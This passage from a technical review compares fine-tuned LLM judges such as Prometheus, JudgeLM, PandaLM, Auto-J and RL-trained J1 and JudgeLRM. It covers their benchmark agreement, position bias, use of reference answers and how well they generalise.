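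Prometheus is therefore still a reference-based metric, like BLEU and ROUGE. It is much better than they are because it can recognise a paraphrase and grade tone or clarity by the rubric, but it still needs a good reference answer to every question. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write these answers for Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. This is cheap, but users still need a stronger model once per question, and that model's mistakes may carry over into Prometheus's grades.

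In the Prometheus 2 paper, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores, this time without retraining the judges. They used FLASK and BiGGen Bench, a newer set in which every item has its own rubric.

| Judge | FLASK, without reference | FLASK, with | BiGGen Bench, without | BiGGen Bench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.320 | 0.322 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.425 | 0.545 | 0.403 | 0.455 |
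| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.411 | 0.555 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.554 | 0.599 |

Mixtral gained almost nothing from the reference answer until it received the Prometheus training, so the training seems in large part to teach the model to use a reference. GPT-4 also benefited from the reference, but it did better without one than Prometheus 2 did with one.

Later work on other judges supports using references, with conditions. Judges that score single answers without a reference are unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten scores for each response and found that at least one in five scores differed from the most frequent one. Most scores were also near the top of the scale.

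In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models judge pairs of answers from five datasets that include human verdicts. Their prompt without a reference reached 73.7% accuracy. Two older prompts that included an answer by GPT-4o but said little about how to use it reached 74.0% and 74.8%. A new prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage extra content reached 79.1%.

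A reference helps most when there is only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on factual questions from the HaluEval dataset. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. For summaries, giving the judge a reference summary in place of the article did not help. It scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 when it saw neither. The judge marked correct sentences as wrong, presumably because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out.

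Even strong judges can follow a reference too closely. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked judges to grade the sequence of software tools that an AI agent chose for a task. Showing the judges a correct sequence as a reference lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with a rule-based scorer by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9 points. Both judges marked down sequences that were in a different order from the reference, even when the order didn't matter.

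Judges also make the opposite error. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by them, but many ignored the reference and relied on their own knowledge. This might protect a developer from mistakes in the reference answers, but it is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

The Prometheus format is still in use. A BiGGen Bench prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) contains a rubric and a reference answer that would score 5, and requires reasoning before the score. It also includes an instruction not to penalise a valid answer merely because its wording differs from the reference.

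### Later models in the family

*Prometheus-Vision* (2024) extended the approach to models that answer questions about images, with a training set of 15,000 criteria. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested the training recipe most thoroughly in *M-Prometheus*. They built judges of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for many languages by starting from Qwen2.5 and adding training data in five languages besides English, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher model. Half of the added items have no reference answer, so the judge also learns to grade without one.

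The first three columns give accuracy in choosing the better of two answers. MM-Eval is multilingual, and native speakers produced most of it. RewardBench is in English, and M-RewardBench is a translation of it into 23 languages. The LitEval column gives Kendall's τ between the judges' scores and human rankings of translated book excerpts. The judges scored these excerpts without a reference.

| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | LitEval |
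|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 64.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 0.31 |
| M-Prometheus, 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 0.39 |

M-Prometheus beat GPT-4o on MM-Eval and on literary translation, tasks close to its new training data. On the two versions of RewardBench it did slightly worse than the Qwen model it started from.

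Pombal and colleagues also trained several base models on the English data from Prometheus 2. Replacing Mistral-7B, the original base, with Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on M-RewardBench from 64.5% to 78.2%. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.0% without the training, and the training slightly lowered its accuracy on RewardBench and MM-Eval. So the data that improved Mistral in 2024 added almost nothing to Qwen2.5's general ability to choose the better answer a year later, though it did help with literary translation, where τ rose from 0.18 to 0.28. Pombal and colleagues trained on both datasets together for this test, so merging separately trained models might have done better.

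Researchers still use these judges. *BoRP* (2026) chose the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus as its example of a specialised judge, partly because it supports Chinese. *RARE* (October 2026) used a variant of the larger Prometheus 2 to score answers on BiGGen Bench. However, these judges are a poor choice for difficult questions. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists accuracies of 35% to 40% for the Prometheus 2 models and 79% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model from 2024.

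## How does JudgeLM learn to compare two answers?

JudgeLM learned from pairs of answers that chatbots gave to the same task, which GPT-4 then scored, rather than from answers written to fit a score, as Prometheus did. Zhu and colleagues wanted a judge that developers could run on their own machines, without sending data to a company whose model might change. They published the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but the main experiments use models from 2023.

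### The data

Zhu and colleagues sampled 105,000 tasks from four public collections of chatbot instructions. They collected answers from 11 open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, added the reference answer to the pool, and drew two answers at random for each task. The pair can therefore include the reference answer, and does so one time in six if all 11 models answered every task.

GPT-4 scored each candidate answer from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained its scores. It did this once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without. For most tasks, its scores and judgments differed depending on whether it saw the reference.

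The training set has 100,000 tasks and cost about $4,000. The researchers labelled the 5,000 test tasks themselves without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, then compared the two sets of labels. They don't report how many labels they changed, and they still call GPT-4's annotations the ground truth in their main results.

### Scores first, reasons later

JudgeLM's first line of output contains only two scores, one for each answer, such as "8 2". The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores mean a tie. An explanation follows if the user wants one. Before it was trained as a judge, Vicuna-13B, one of the chat models JudgeLM starts from, failed to produce the two scores on 77% of the test questions, while the trained models always produced them.

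Stopping after the first line saves most of the work. The table gives the time needed to judge 5,000 pairs on A100 GPUs.

| Model | Writes reasons? | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Yes | 1 | 6 h 40 min |
| JudgeLM-7B | No | 1 | 24 min |
| JudgeLM-7B | Yes | 8 | 50 min |
| JudgeLM-7B | No | 8 | 3 min |
| JudgeLM-13B | No | 8 | 5 min |
| JudgeLM-33B | No | 8 | 15 min |

Zhu and colleagues describe the 3-minute run as 133 times faster than PandaLM, an earlier fine-tuned judge (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Leaving out the reasons makes the run about 17 times faster, and using eight GPUs instead of one accounts for the remaining factor of 8. PandaLM's training examples also put the verdict before the reason, so it could probably stop after the verdict too.

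The two-number format can also be used to grade a single answer. The user puts the reference answer in the first slot with a score of 10 already filled in, and JudgeLM supplies the second score. JudgeLM can also score three answers at once, and the 33B model's rankings of three answers matched those from separate pairwise comparisons in 93.48% of cases.

The drawback of this order is that the reasons can't influence the scores. In one example, the task is to categorise four flowers. One answer labels each as a shrub, an annual or a perennial, while the other just repeats the list under the word "Flower". An early version of JudgeLM gave 8 to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other, so the scores depended largely on position. Yet when the bare list came first, the explanation justified its higher score by describing it as concise and accurate, and the other answer's categories as uncommon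 in horticulture.

### Three training techniques

Zhu and colleagues used **swap augmentation** to counter this position bias. They made copies of training examples, reversed the two answers and swapped their scores to match, so position no longer helped to predict the score. With this training, JudgeLM gave the flower categories 8 and the bare list 2 in both orders.

Swap augmentation assumes that GPT-4 would have given the same verdict in either order, but GPT-4 changed its verdict on about 14% of the test pairs when the answers were swapped. PandaLM's developers had asked their teacher model, GPT-3.5, to judge each pair in both orders, and discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts. Swap augmentation instead keeps such pairs and trains JudgeLM to be more consistent than GPT-4.

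The swapped explanations are less reliable than the swapped scores. The example that Zhu and colleagues print still gives the wrong assistant's number in one place. JudgeLM's explanation of the flower verdict has a similar mix-up, although its scores are right.

**Reference support** is meant for questions that the judge can't answer on its own. One task is to say which of seven companies make semiconductors and which sell cloud software. Without a reference, the judge gave a mostly correct answer 2 and gave 8 to one that called Intel and AMD cloud-software companies. A judge trained with references gave the mostly correct answer 8 and the other 3.

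Users can also change the judge's verdict by changing the reference. In one example, someone shoots one of five birds in a tree, and the question is how many remain. With "four" as the reference, JudgeLM scored the answer "four" 10 and the answer "none" 1. With a reference saying that the noise scared all the birds away, the scores were 3 and 10. Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to set preferences without retraining, but a wrong reference can also produce a wrong verdict.

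**Reference drop** stops the judge from depending on one prompt format by randomly replacing some training examples that have references with versions that have none. In a task about the *Mona Lisa*, one answer is a single correct sentence, while the other repeats itself and then drifts into advice about pets. A judge trained without references scored the correct sentence 7 and the rambling answer 4. When the prompt included a reference, the same judge scored them 2 and 8. After training with reference drop, the judge scored them 6 and 4 in both formats.

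### What each technique contributes

To measure position bias, Zhu and colleagues reverse each pair and see whether the verdict changes. Let b₁ be the share of pairs in which an answer does better in the first position than in the second, and b₂ the share in which it does better in the second. Then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - b_1 - b_2 \qquad \text{gap} = |b_1 - b_2|$$

The gap can be small even when consistency is poor, because the two kinds of error may cancel out. The table gives percentages for the 7B model trained on 3,500 examples.

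| Training | Reference in test prompt? | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no references | No | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 |
| Swap augmentation | No | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 |
| Explanation before scores | No | 75.54 | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 |
| Plain, no references | Yes | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 | 2.81 |
| With references | Yes | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 | 7.22 |
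| With references | No | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 | 5.71 |
| Reference drop | No | 76.86 | 77.13 | 17.30 | 5.57 |
| Reference drop | Yes | 80.35 | 81.24 | 11.48 | 7.28 |

Swap augmentation raised consistency from 73.45% to 78.89%, about as much as training on 10,000 plain examples instead of 3,500 (78.25%). It changed agreement by only 0.64 points, which could be chance. Position bias remained, with errors in favour of the first answer still more than twice as common as errors in favour of the second.

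Training and testing JudgeLM with references raised agreement by 4.28 points. GPT-4 also judged the tasks again with references, and some of the gain may come from these new labels being easier to predict.

The format problem is clear in only one direction in JudgeLM's results, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as affecting both kinds of judge. When the prompt included a reference, a judge trained without references scored 73.09%, well below the 80.15% of a judge trained with them. But the judge trained with references did almost as well without one as the judge trained for that format (75.69% compared with 75.87%). Reference drop still seems worthwhile, because a single model trained with it did at least as well in each format as the judge trained for that format.

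### Should the explanation come first?

When JudgeLM wrote its explanation before the scores, the gap between its bias toward the first answer and its bias toward the second fell from 13.11 to 4.50 points, while agreement stayed flat. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explaining first reduces position bias. But the gap narrowed because the judge favoured the first answer less often and the second more often. Consistency rose by less than one point, and about a quarter of verdicts still changed with the order of the answers.

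The smaller gap matters if a developer always puts a new system's answers first, because a large gap would then inflate that system's win rate. If the developer randomises the order, the gap cancels out over many comparisons, and explaining first takes much longer for little benefit.

Wang and colleagues often found that judges were less accurate when they explained their reasoning before scoring. The same drop appears when a judge scores two answers in one prompt, as JudgeLM does. With mean scores, GPT-4o reached 87.1% on RewardBench with an explanation first and 87.6% without one. Llama-3.1-8B reached 72.1% with an explanation first and 76.8% without one.

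Users of the released JudgeLM can't easily make it explain its judgment before giving scores. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) rewrote the prompt to ask for the explanation first, but JudgeLM-7B still wrote its scores first.

### Larger models and more data

Zhu and colleagues also trained JudgeLM without the three techniques, at three model sizes and on four amounts of data. Each cell shows agreement with GPT-4, followed by consistency in brackets.

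| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.87% (73.45%) | 80.61% (78.91%) | 85.38% (85.16%) |
| 10,000 | 78.89% (78.25%) | 83.19% (81.90%) | 87.49% (86.40%) |
| 30,000 | 81.43% (80.89%) | 84.39% (82.99%) | 88.84% (87.34%) |
| 100,000 | 83.71% (82.62%) | 85.87% (83.01%) | 90.06% (87.93%) |

Model size mattered more than the amount of training data over these ranges. The 33B model trained on 3,500 examples beat the 7B model trained on 100,000. At four cents per task, those 3,500 labels would have cost about $140, although the larger model costs more to run. Agreement still rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points in the last step, to 100,000 examples.

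The base model also matters. With all three techniques in use, replacing Vicuna-7B with the newer LLaMA2-chat raised agreement from 81.11% to 83.87%, close to the 84.33% of JudgeLM-13B.

The paper's claim of more than 90% agreement comes from the 90.06% in the table, the result for a model trained without swap augmentation, reference support or reference drop. With all three, JudgeLM-33B reached 89.03% agreement without a reference in the prompt and 89.32% with one. Without a reference, the three techniques lowered agreement by 2.6 points for the 7B model, 1.5 for 13B and 1.0 for 33B, but raised consistency by 1.0, 2.0 and 3.4 points respectively.

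This trade-off makes sense if some of GPT-4's labels depend on the order of the answers, because a judge that ignores order will sometimes disagree with those labels and may be a better judge as a result. JudgeLM-33B with all three techniques had a consistency of 91.36%, compared with 85.82% for GPT-4.

Newer tests penalise judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing in both orders as standard practice and counts a verdict as correct only if it is right both times. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, also tested JudgeLM in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under the stricter rule, JudgeLM-33B's score of 89.03% on its own test set would fall to between 80.4% and 89.0%, because 8.64% of its verdicts changed with the order. Position bias is still common in other judges.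 In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

### Does JudgeLM agree better than people do?

Zhu and colleagues write that JudgeLM's agreement of more than 90% "even surpasses human-to-human agreement". The human figure is 82%, and it comes from a different dataset. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Two people chose the same winner 81% of the time on the first part and 82% on the second. These figures exclude ties, so guessing would give 50%. With ties included, agreement was 63% and 67%, and guessing would give 33%.

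JudgeLM's test includes ties, so 82% is a generous figure for human agreement. The larger problem is that the 82% measures how often two people shared a preference, while the 90% measures how often JudgeLM reproduced the verdicts of a model whose judgments it had trained on. High agreement with that model doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

Huang and colleagues ran the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test set, and it matched the earlier GPT-4's labels only 84.24% of the time. JudgeLM-33B matched them more often, probably because it had learned the earlier version's tendencies. The 90% agreement is good evidence that JudgeLM can replace most calls to that earlier version on similar tasks, but it doesn't show that JudgeLM judges better than people.

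A small comparison in the appendix of the JudgeLM paper tests the claim more directly, because it measures the judge and a person against the same standard. Zhu and colleagues took one person's verdicts on the paper's own benchmark as the ground truth. JudgeLM-33B agreed with those verdicts 90.72% of the time, GPT-4 84.48% and a second person 79.82%.

However, Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of pairs or say who the two people were. The result is also surprising because JudgeLM was trained to imitate GPT-4. The two models disagreed on about 11% of the test set. If the comparison used the same pairs and labels, the person must have sided with JudgeLM in at least 57% of those disagreements and with GPT-4 in at most 22%. Training could have averaged out some of GPT-4's random errors, but an independent test would make the result much more convincing.

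The PandaLM test set provides human labels from outside the JudgeLM project. It has 999 pairs of answers from five models with about 7 billion parameters each, and JudgeLM was not trained on PandaLM's data. The last row is an estimate based on the annotators' published kappa values.

| Judge | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 59.26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.96% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 65.07% |
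| GPT-4, as first reported | 66.47% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 68.97% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 75.18% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 75.78% |
| Two human annotators, estimated | 91–93% |

JudgeLM-33B's lead of almost 9 points over the first result for GPT-4, its teacher, may partly reflect how GPT-4 was tested. In *PandaLM*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Their published counts add up to 330 ties for GPT-4 and 105 for the human labels, so at least 225 of GPT-4's ties were wrong. Even if all its other verdicts had been right, GPT-4 could not have scored above 77.5%. These surplus ties make up about two thirds of its 335 errors.

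Zhu and colleagues took the GPT-4 figure from the PandaLM paper and don't say whether they applied the same rule to JudgeLM. They object that judging each pair twice is slow, so JudgeLM probably judged each pair once. If so, part of its lead may come from the difference in scoring procedure.

Huang and colleagues tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 75.78%, slightly above JudgeLM-33B. With 999 pairs, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the two are effectively equal. Huang and colleagues also measured 68.17% for JudgeLM-7B, about 3 points higher than in the JudgeLM paper, so differences in the test procedure also affect the scores. The PandaLM results support the claim that JudgeLM-33B was about as good as GPT-4 at comparing short answers from small 2023 models.

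They don't support the claim about people. The three PandaLM annotators had kappa values of 0.85 to 0.88. The final labels were 10.5% ties, 42.2% wins for the first answer and 47.2% wins for the second. If each annotator used the labels in about these proportions, chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.105^2 + 0.422^2 + 0.472^2 \approx 0.41$$

and a kappa of 0.85 corresponds to an observed agreement of

$$p_o = p_e + \kappa\,(1 - p_e) \approx 0.41 + 0.85 \times 0.59 \approx 0.91$$

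JudgeLM-33B is about 16 points below that. The comparison favours the annotators, because the PandaLM team started with about 2,500 pairs and removed those on which the annotators strongly disagreed. The gap would probably be smaller on the full set, but nobody has published JudgeLM's score on the removed pairs.

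## Can a fine-tuned judge stand in for a large general model?

A fine-tuned judge such as JudgeLM is cheap to run, stays the same from one year's test to the next, and lets developers keep customers' conversations on their own machines. It also scores about as well as GPT-4 on its own test set. Huang and colleagues checked whether such scores hold up elsewhere and concluded, in the title of their 2025 Findings of the ACL paper, that a fine-tuned judge "is not a General Substitute for GPT-4".

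### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J on one another's test sets. Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter judge trained both to compare two answers and to score single ones. The Prometheus column gives Pearson correlations on new rubrics, and the other columns give agreement with each test's labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | MT-Bench |
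|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.3% | 0.384 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 40.0% | 0.386 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.6% | 0.591 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58% | 29.03% | 16.2% | 0.869 | 53.2% |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.24% | 45.25% | 47.8% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 72.57% | 64.36% | 42.7% | 0.563 | – |
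| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% | 0.743 | 66.9% |

Prometheus was trained only to score single answers. When it had to choose between two, it agreed with 24.58% of the labels on JudgeLM's test, less than the third expected from guessing at random among win, loss and tie. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised agreement to 54.24%. On PandaLM's test, the same method reached 45.25%, slightly less than a judge that always prefers the second answer (47.2%). Ties are a likely cause, because two answers scored from 1 to 5 often get the same score, while only about a tenth of PandaLM's labels are ties.

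Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge does best on the format it was trained on and drops sharply elsewhere. The drop is clear for Prometheus, but Auto-J beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM-7B nearly equals PandaLM there. Both had already been trained to compare two answers. Auto-J, which was trained on two formats, also beat GPT-3.5 in all of the first four columns. This suggests that changing the format hurts performance more than changing the dataset, and that broader training helps. Prometheus 2, which Huang and colleagues didn't test, can both score single answers and compare two.

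Huang and colleagues also asked the judges about one quality at a time. On HaluEval's factual questions, where random guessing would give 50% accuracy, Auto-J scored 58.3%, Prometheus-7B 47.9% and GPT-4 72.5%. Switching back to the original, general prompts changed the two fine-tuned judges' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on the three HaluEval tests. Huang and colleagues infer that these judges no longer respond to new instructions, but one of their own results contradicts this. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, Auto-J's accuracy was 86.9% with a prompt about safety and 71.8% with its original prompt.

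The paper's results on prompting techniques are also more mixed than its text suggests. Huang and colleagues write that chain of thought and worked examples both improve the commercial models by a large margin, while the fine-tuned judges hardly benefit. On PandaLM's test, worked examples lowered JudgeLM-7B's accuracy from 68.17% to 41.14%, but they also lowered GPT-4's from 75.78% to 64.86%. Chain of thought raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

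### Wrong answers that look better

LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers an answer that follows the instruction to one that merely looks good. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, collected 419 pairs of answers. They drew 100 pairs, the Natural set, from existing preference data, and filtered or edited them so that one answer was objectively better. The other 319 are adversarial. Experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time, while human judges in MT-Bench agreed 63% of the time.

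The largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For each pair, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger writer, usually a better model, produced the competing answer by responding to the similar one. If the user asks for a list of a town's bridges, for instance, the competing answer might be a polished essay on the town's history.

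They then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the answers in both orders, dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. The table gives the accuracy Huang and colleagues report. The last column weights each subset by its number of pairs.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | All 419 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
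| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 36.3% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 42.6% | 26.1% | 31.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% | 36.0% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

Huang and colleagues label the last row as the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but all five subset scores are identical to those Zeng and colleagues published in October 2023, so the row almost certainly describes the earlier GPT-4.

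Much of the shortfall below 50%, the score expected from guessing, comes from the filter, which kept only pairs that ChatGPT had misjudged at least half the time. Any judge with similar weaknesses will therefore score below chance. Zeng and colleagues found that general models without judge training, including Llama-2-70B-Chat and Falcon-180B, also did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. Huang and colleagues didn't test the models that the four judges were fine-tuned from, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning made the problem worse. The Natural set is better evidence against the fine-tuned judges, because it had no such filter and GPT-4 still led the best of them by 23.5 points.

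GPT-4 could also improve without retraining. A few written rules, such as prioritizing whether the answer carries out the instruction, raised its Neighbor score from 64.2% to 78.7%. The score rose to 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote criteria for the specific instruction and a reference answer.

General models have improved since. In November 2026, Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* measured 87.8% on all 419 pairs for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 91.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

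### Are these judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that all these weaknesses arise because training on a single task has turned each judge into a task-specific classifier, a model that can only sort familiar kinds of input into the labels it learned. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was a version of Vicuna-7B that writes its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a layer that picks a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller and can't write text.

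| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released judge | 82.39% | 68.97% | 53.6% | 0.869 |
| Vicuna-7B, writes a verdict | 82.44% | 72.37% | 47.6% | 0.815 |
| Vicuna-7B, picks a label | 82.16% | 70.87% | 46.8% | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa | 81.30% | 72.27% | 31.7% | 0.813 |

DeBERTa comes within about one point of JudgeLM-7B on JudgeLM's test. The three new models also gave similar verdicts to one another. Huang and colleagues treated one model's verdicts as correct and scored another's against them. F1 was 83 to 85 between the new models, but only 64 to 65 between any of them and GPT-4.

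This is strong evidence that a high score on JudgeLM's test doesn't require the abilities of a large language model. A developer who only needs verdicts on answers like those in the training data could use a much smaller and cheaper model. But even on such answers, DeBERTa did badly on Auto-J's test, possibly because much of that text is longer than the 512 tokens it read. On PandaLM's test its accuracy matched Vicuna's, but its F1 was 9 points lower, which suggests it had trouble with ties, the rarer verdict.

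The experiment doesn't show that the large judge works the same way as the small one. Two models can match on familiar data and behave very differently on new data, and Huang and colleagues report DeBERTa's results only on test sets that came with its training data. One would also expect similar verdicts from three models that learned from the same labels.

Newer models suggest that the problem is narrow training data rather than classification itself. In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a "decision model" that takes a text and questions with fixed answer options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Other companies then released similar models. They are classifiers, but they accept any question the user writes. Subramanian tested 14 of them as judges, and the best reached 88.5% on LLMBar. On all five benchmarks where the judge had to choose between answers,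 five of the models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off.

### Newer answers and new questions

A judge trained on answers from 2023 chatbots may have trouble judging answers from later ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* trained three open models as judges on olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Judges compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so they couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

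The team tried three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates correct judgments by GPT-4o. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer GPT-4o's correct judgments to its incorrect ones. The third method combines the two. The table gives results for the combined method and the largest judge, Mistral-24B, on questions it had not seen in training. Verdicts had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

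| Judge's training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| On older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| On newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Across all nine combinations of judge and method, judges trained on older answers did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on newer ones. The same three models without judge training also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was 3.6 points with training and 3.5 without, so the newer answers seem to be harder to judge with or without training. The paper instead presents the trained judges' loss as a failure to generalise.

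The gain from retraining is better evidence that a judge goes out of date. On newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gap in the table is 5.9 points, though even the out-of-date judge is 27 points ahead of the untrained model. The loss is smaller in the other direction. On older answers, judges trained on newer ones scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older ones.

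The team also tried updating old judges with a shorter round of training on newer answers. When tested on newer answers, the three updated judges were still about 4 points behind judges trained on such answers from the start, and two of them had gained less than a point from the update. These scores contradict the team's claim that updating largely removes the benefit of starting afresh.

Accuracy fell most on new questions. The best judge was right on 81.3% of pairs when it had seen the question in training with other answers, and on 71.1% when the question was new. The untrained Mistral model scored about the same on both sets of questions, so the new ones weren't harder. About a quarter of the judge's apparent gain from training therefore depended on having seen the questions. On MMLU-Pro, which covers law, science and other subjects, accuracy fell less, by 0.1 to 1.8 points for newer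 answers and 1.2 to 4.5 points for new questions.

### Judges that learn to reason

JudgeLM and Prometheus learned by imitating text from GPT-4. Since 2025 several teams have instead used reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward when the verdict is right. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models in this way with a method called GRPO. The judge makes several attempts at the same pair, and each attempt i gets an advantage

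$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right attempts get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Nobody has to supply a model explanation.

The method needs pairs of answers with a known winner, and Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 of them. For maths problems, the losing answer reaches the wrong result. For ordinary requests, a language model garbles the instruction and its answer to the garbled version becomes the losing one, much as in LLMBar's Neighbor pairs. The trained judges often list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the two candidates against it.

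| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | J1-70B | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% | 87.1% | 90.6% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 68.0% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% | 71.3% | 76.5% |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 48.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| FollowBenchEval (right in both orders) | 52.2% | 69.3% | 62.9% | 71.7% |

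J1 improves on the Llama model it started from in every row, so training a judge doesn't have to narrow what it can evaluate. It improves most on tasks where an answer can be checked and gains almost nothing on human preferences. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, beats J1 on everything except RewardBench, which Whitehouse and colleagues used to choose among versions of J1.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison of training methods because it applies both imitation and reinforcement learning to JudgeLM's training data.

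| Model | Judge training | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 72.29% | 68.50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Imitation | 83.58% | 70.57% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Reinforcement learning | 83.72% | 77.68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.85% | 63.96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation | 82.00% | 73.57% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reinforcement learning | 83.74% | 78.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | – | 78.67% |

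On JudgeLM's test, reinforcement learning beats imitation by less than two points. On PandaLM's human-labelled test, which none of these models had trained for, reinforcement learning leads by 7.1 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. Huang and colleagues' criticism calls for this kind of gain. They had tried to add reasoning by training JudgeLM-7B to imitate explanations that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote to fit the existing scores, but its accuracy on JudgeLM's test fell from 82.74% to 77.96%. A judge seems to learn much less from copying justifications for known verdicts than from having to find the verdicts itself.

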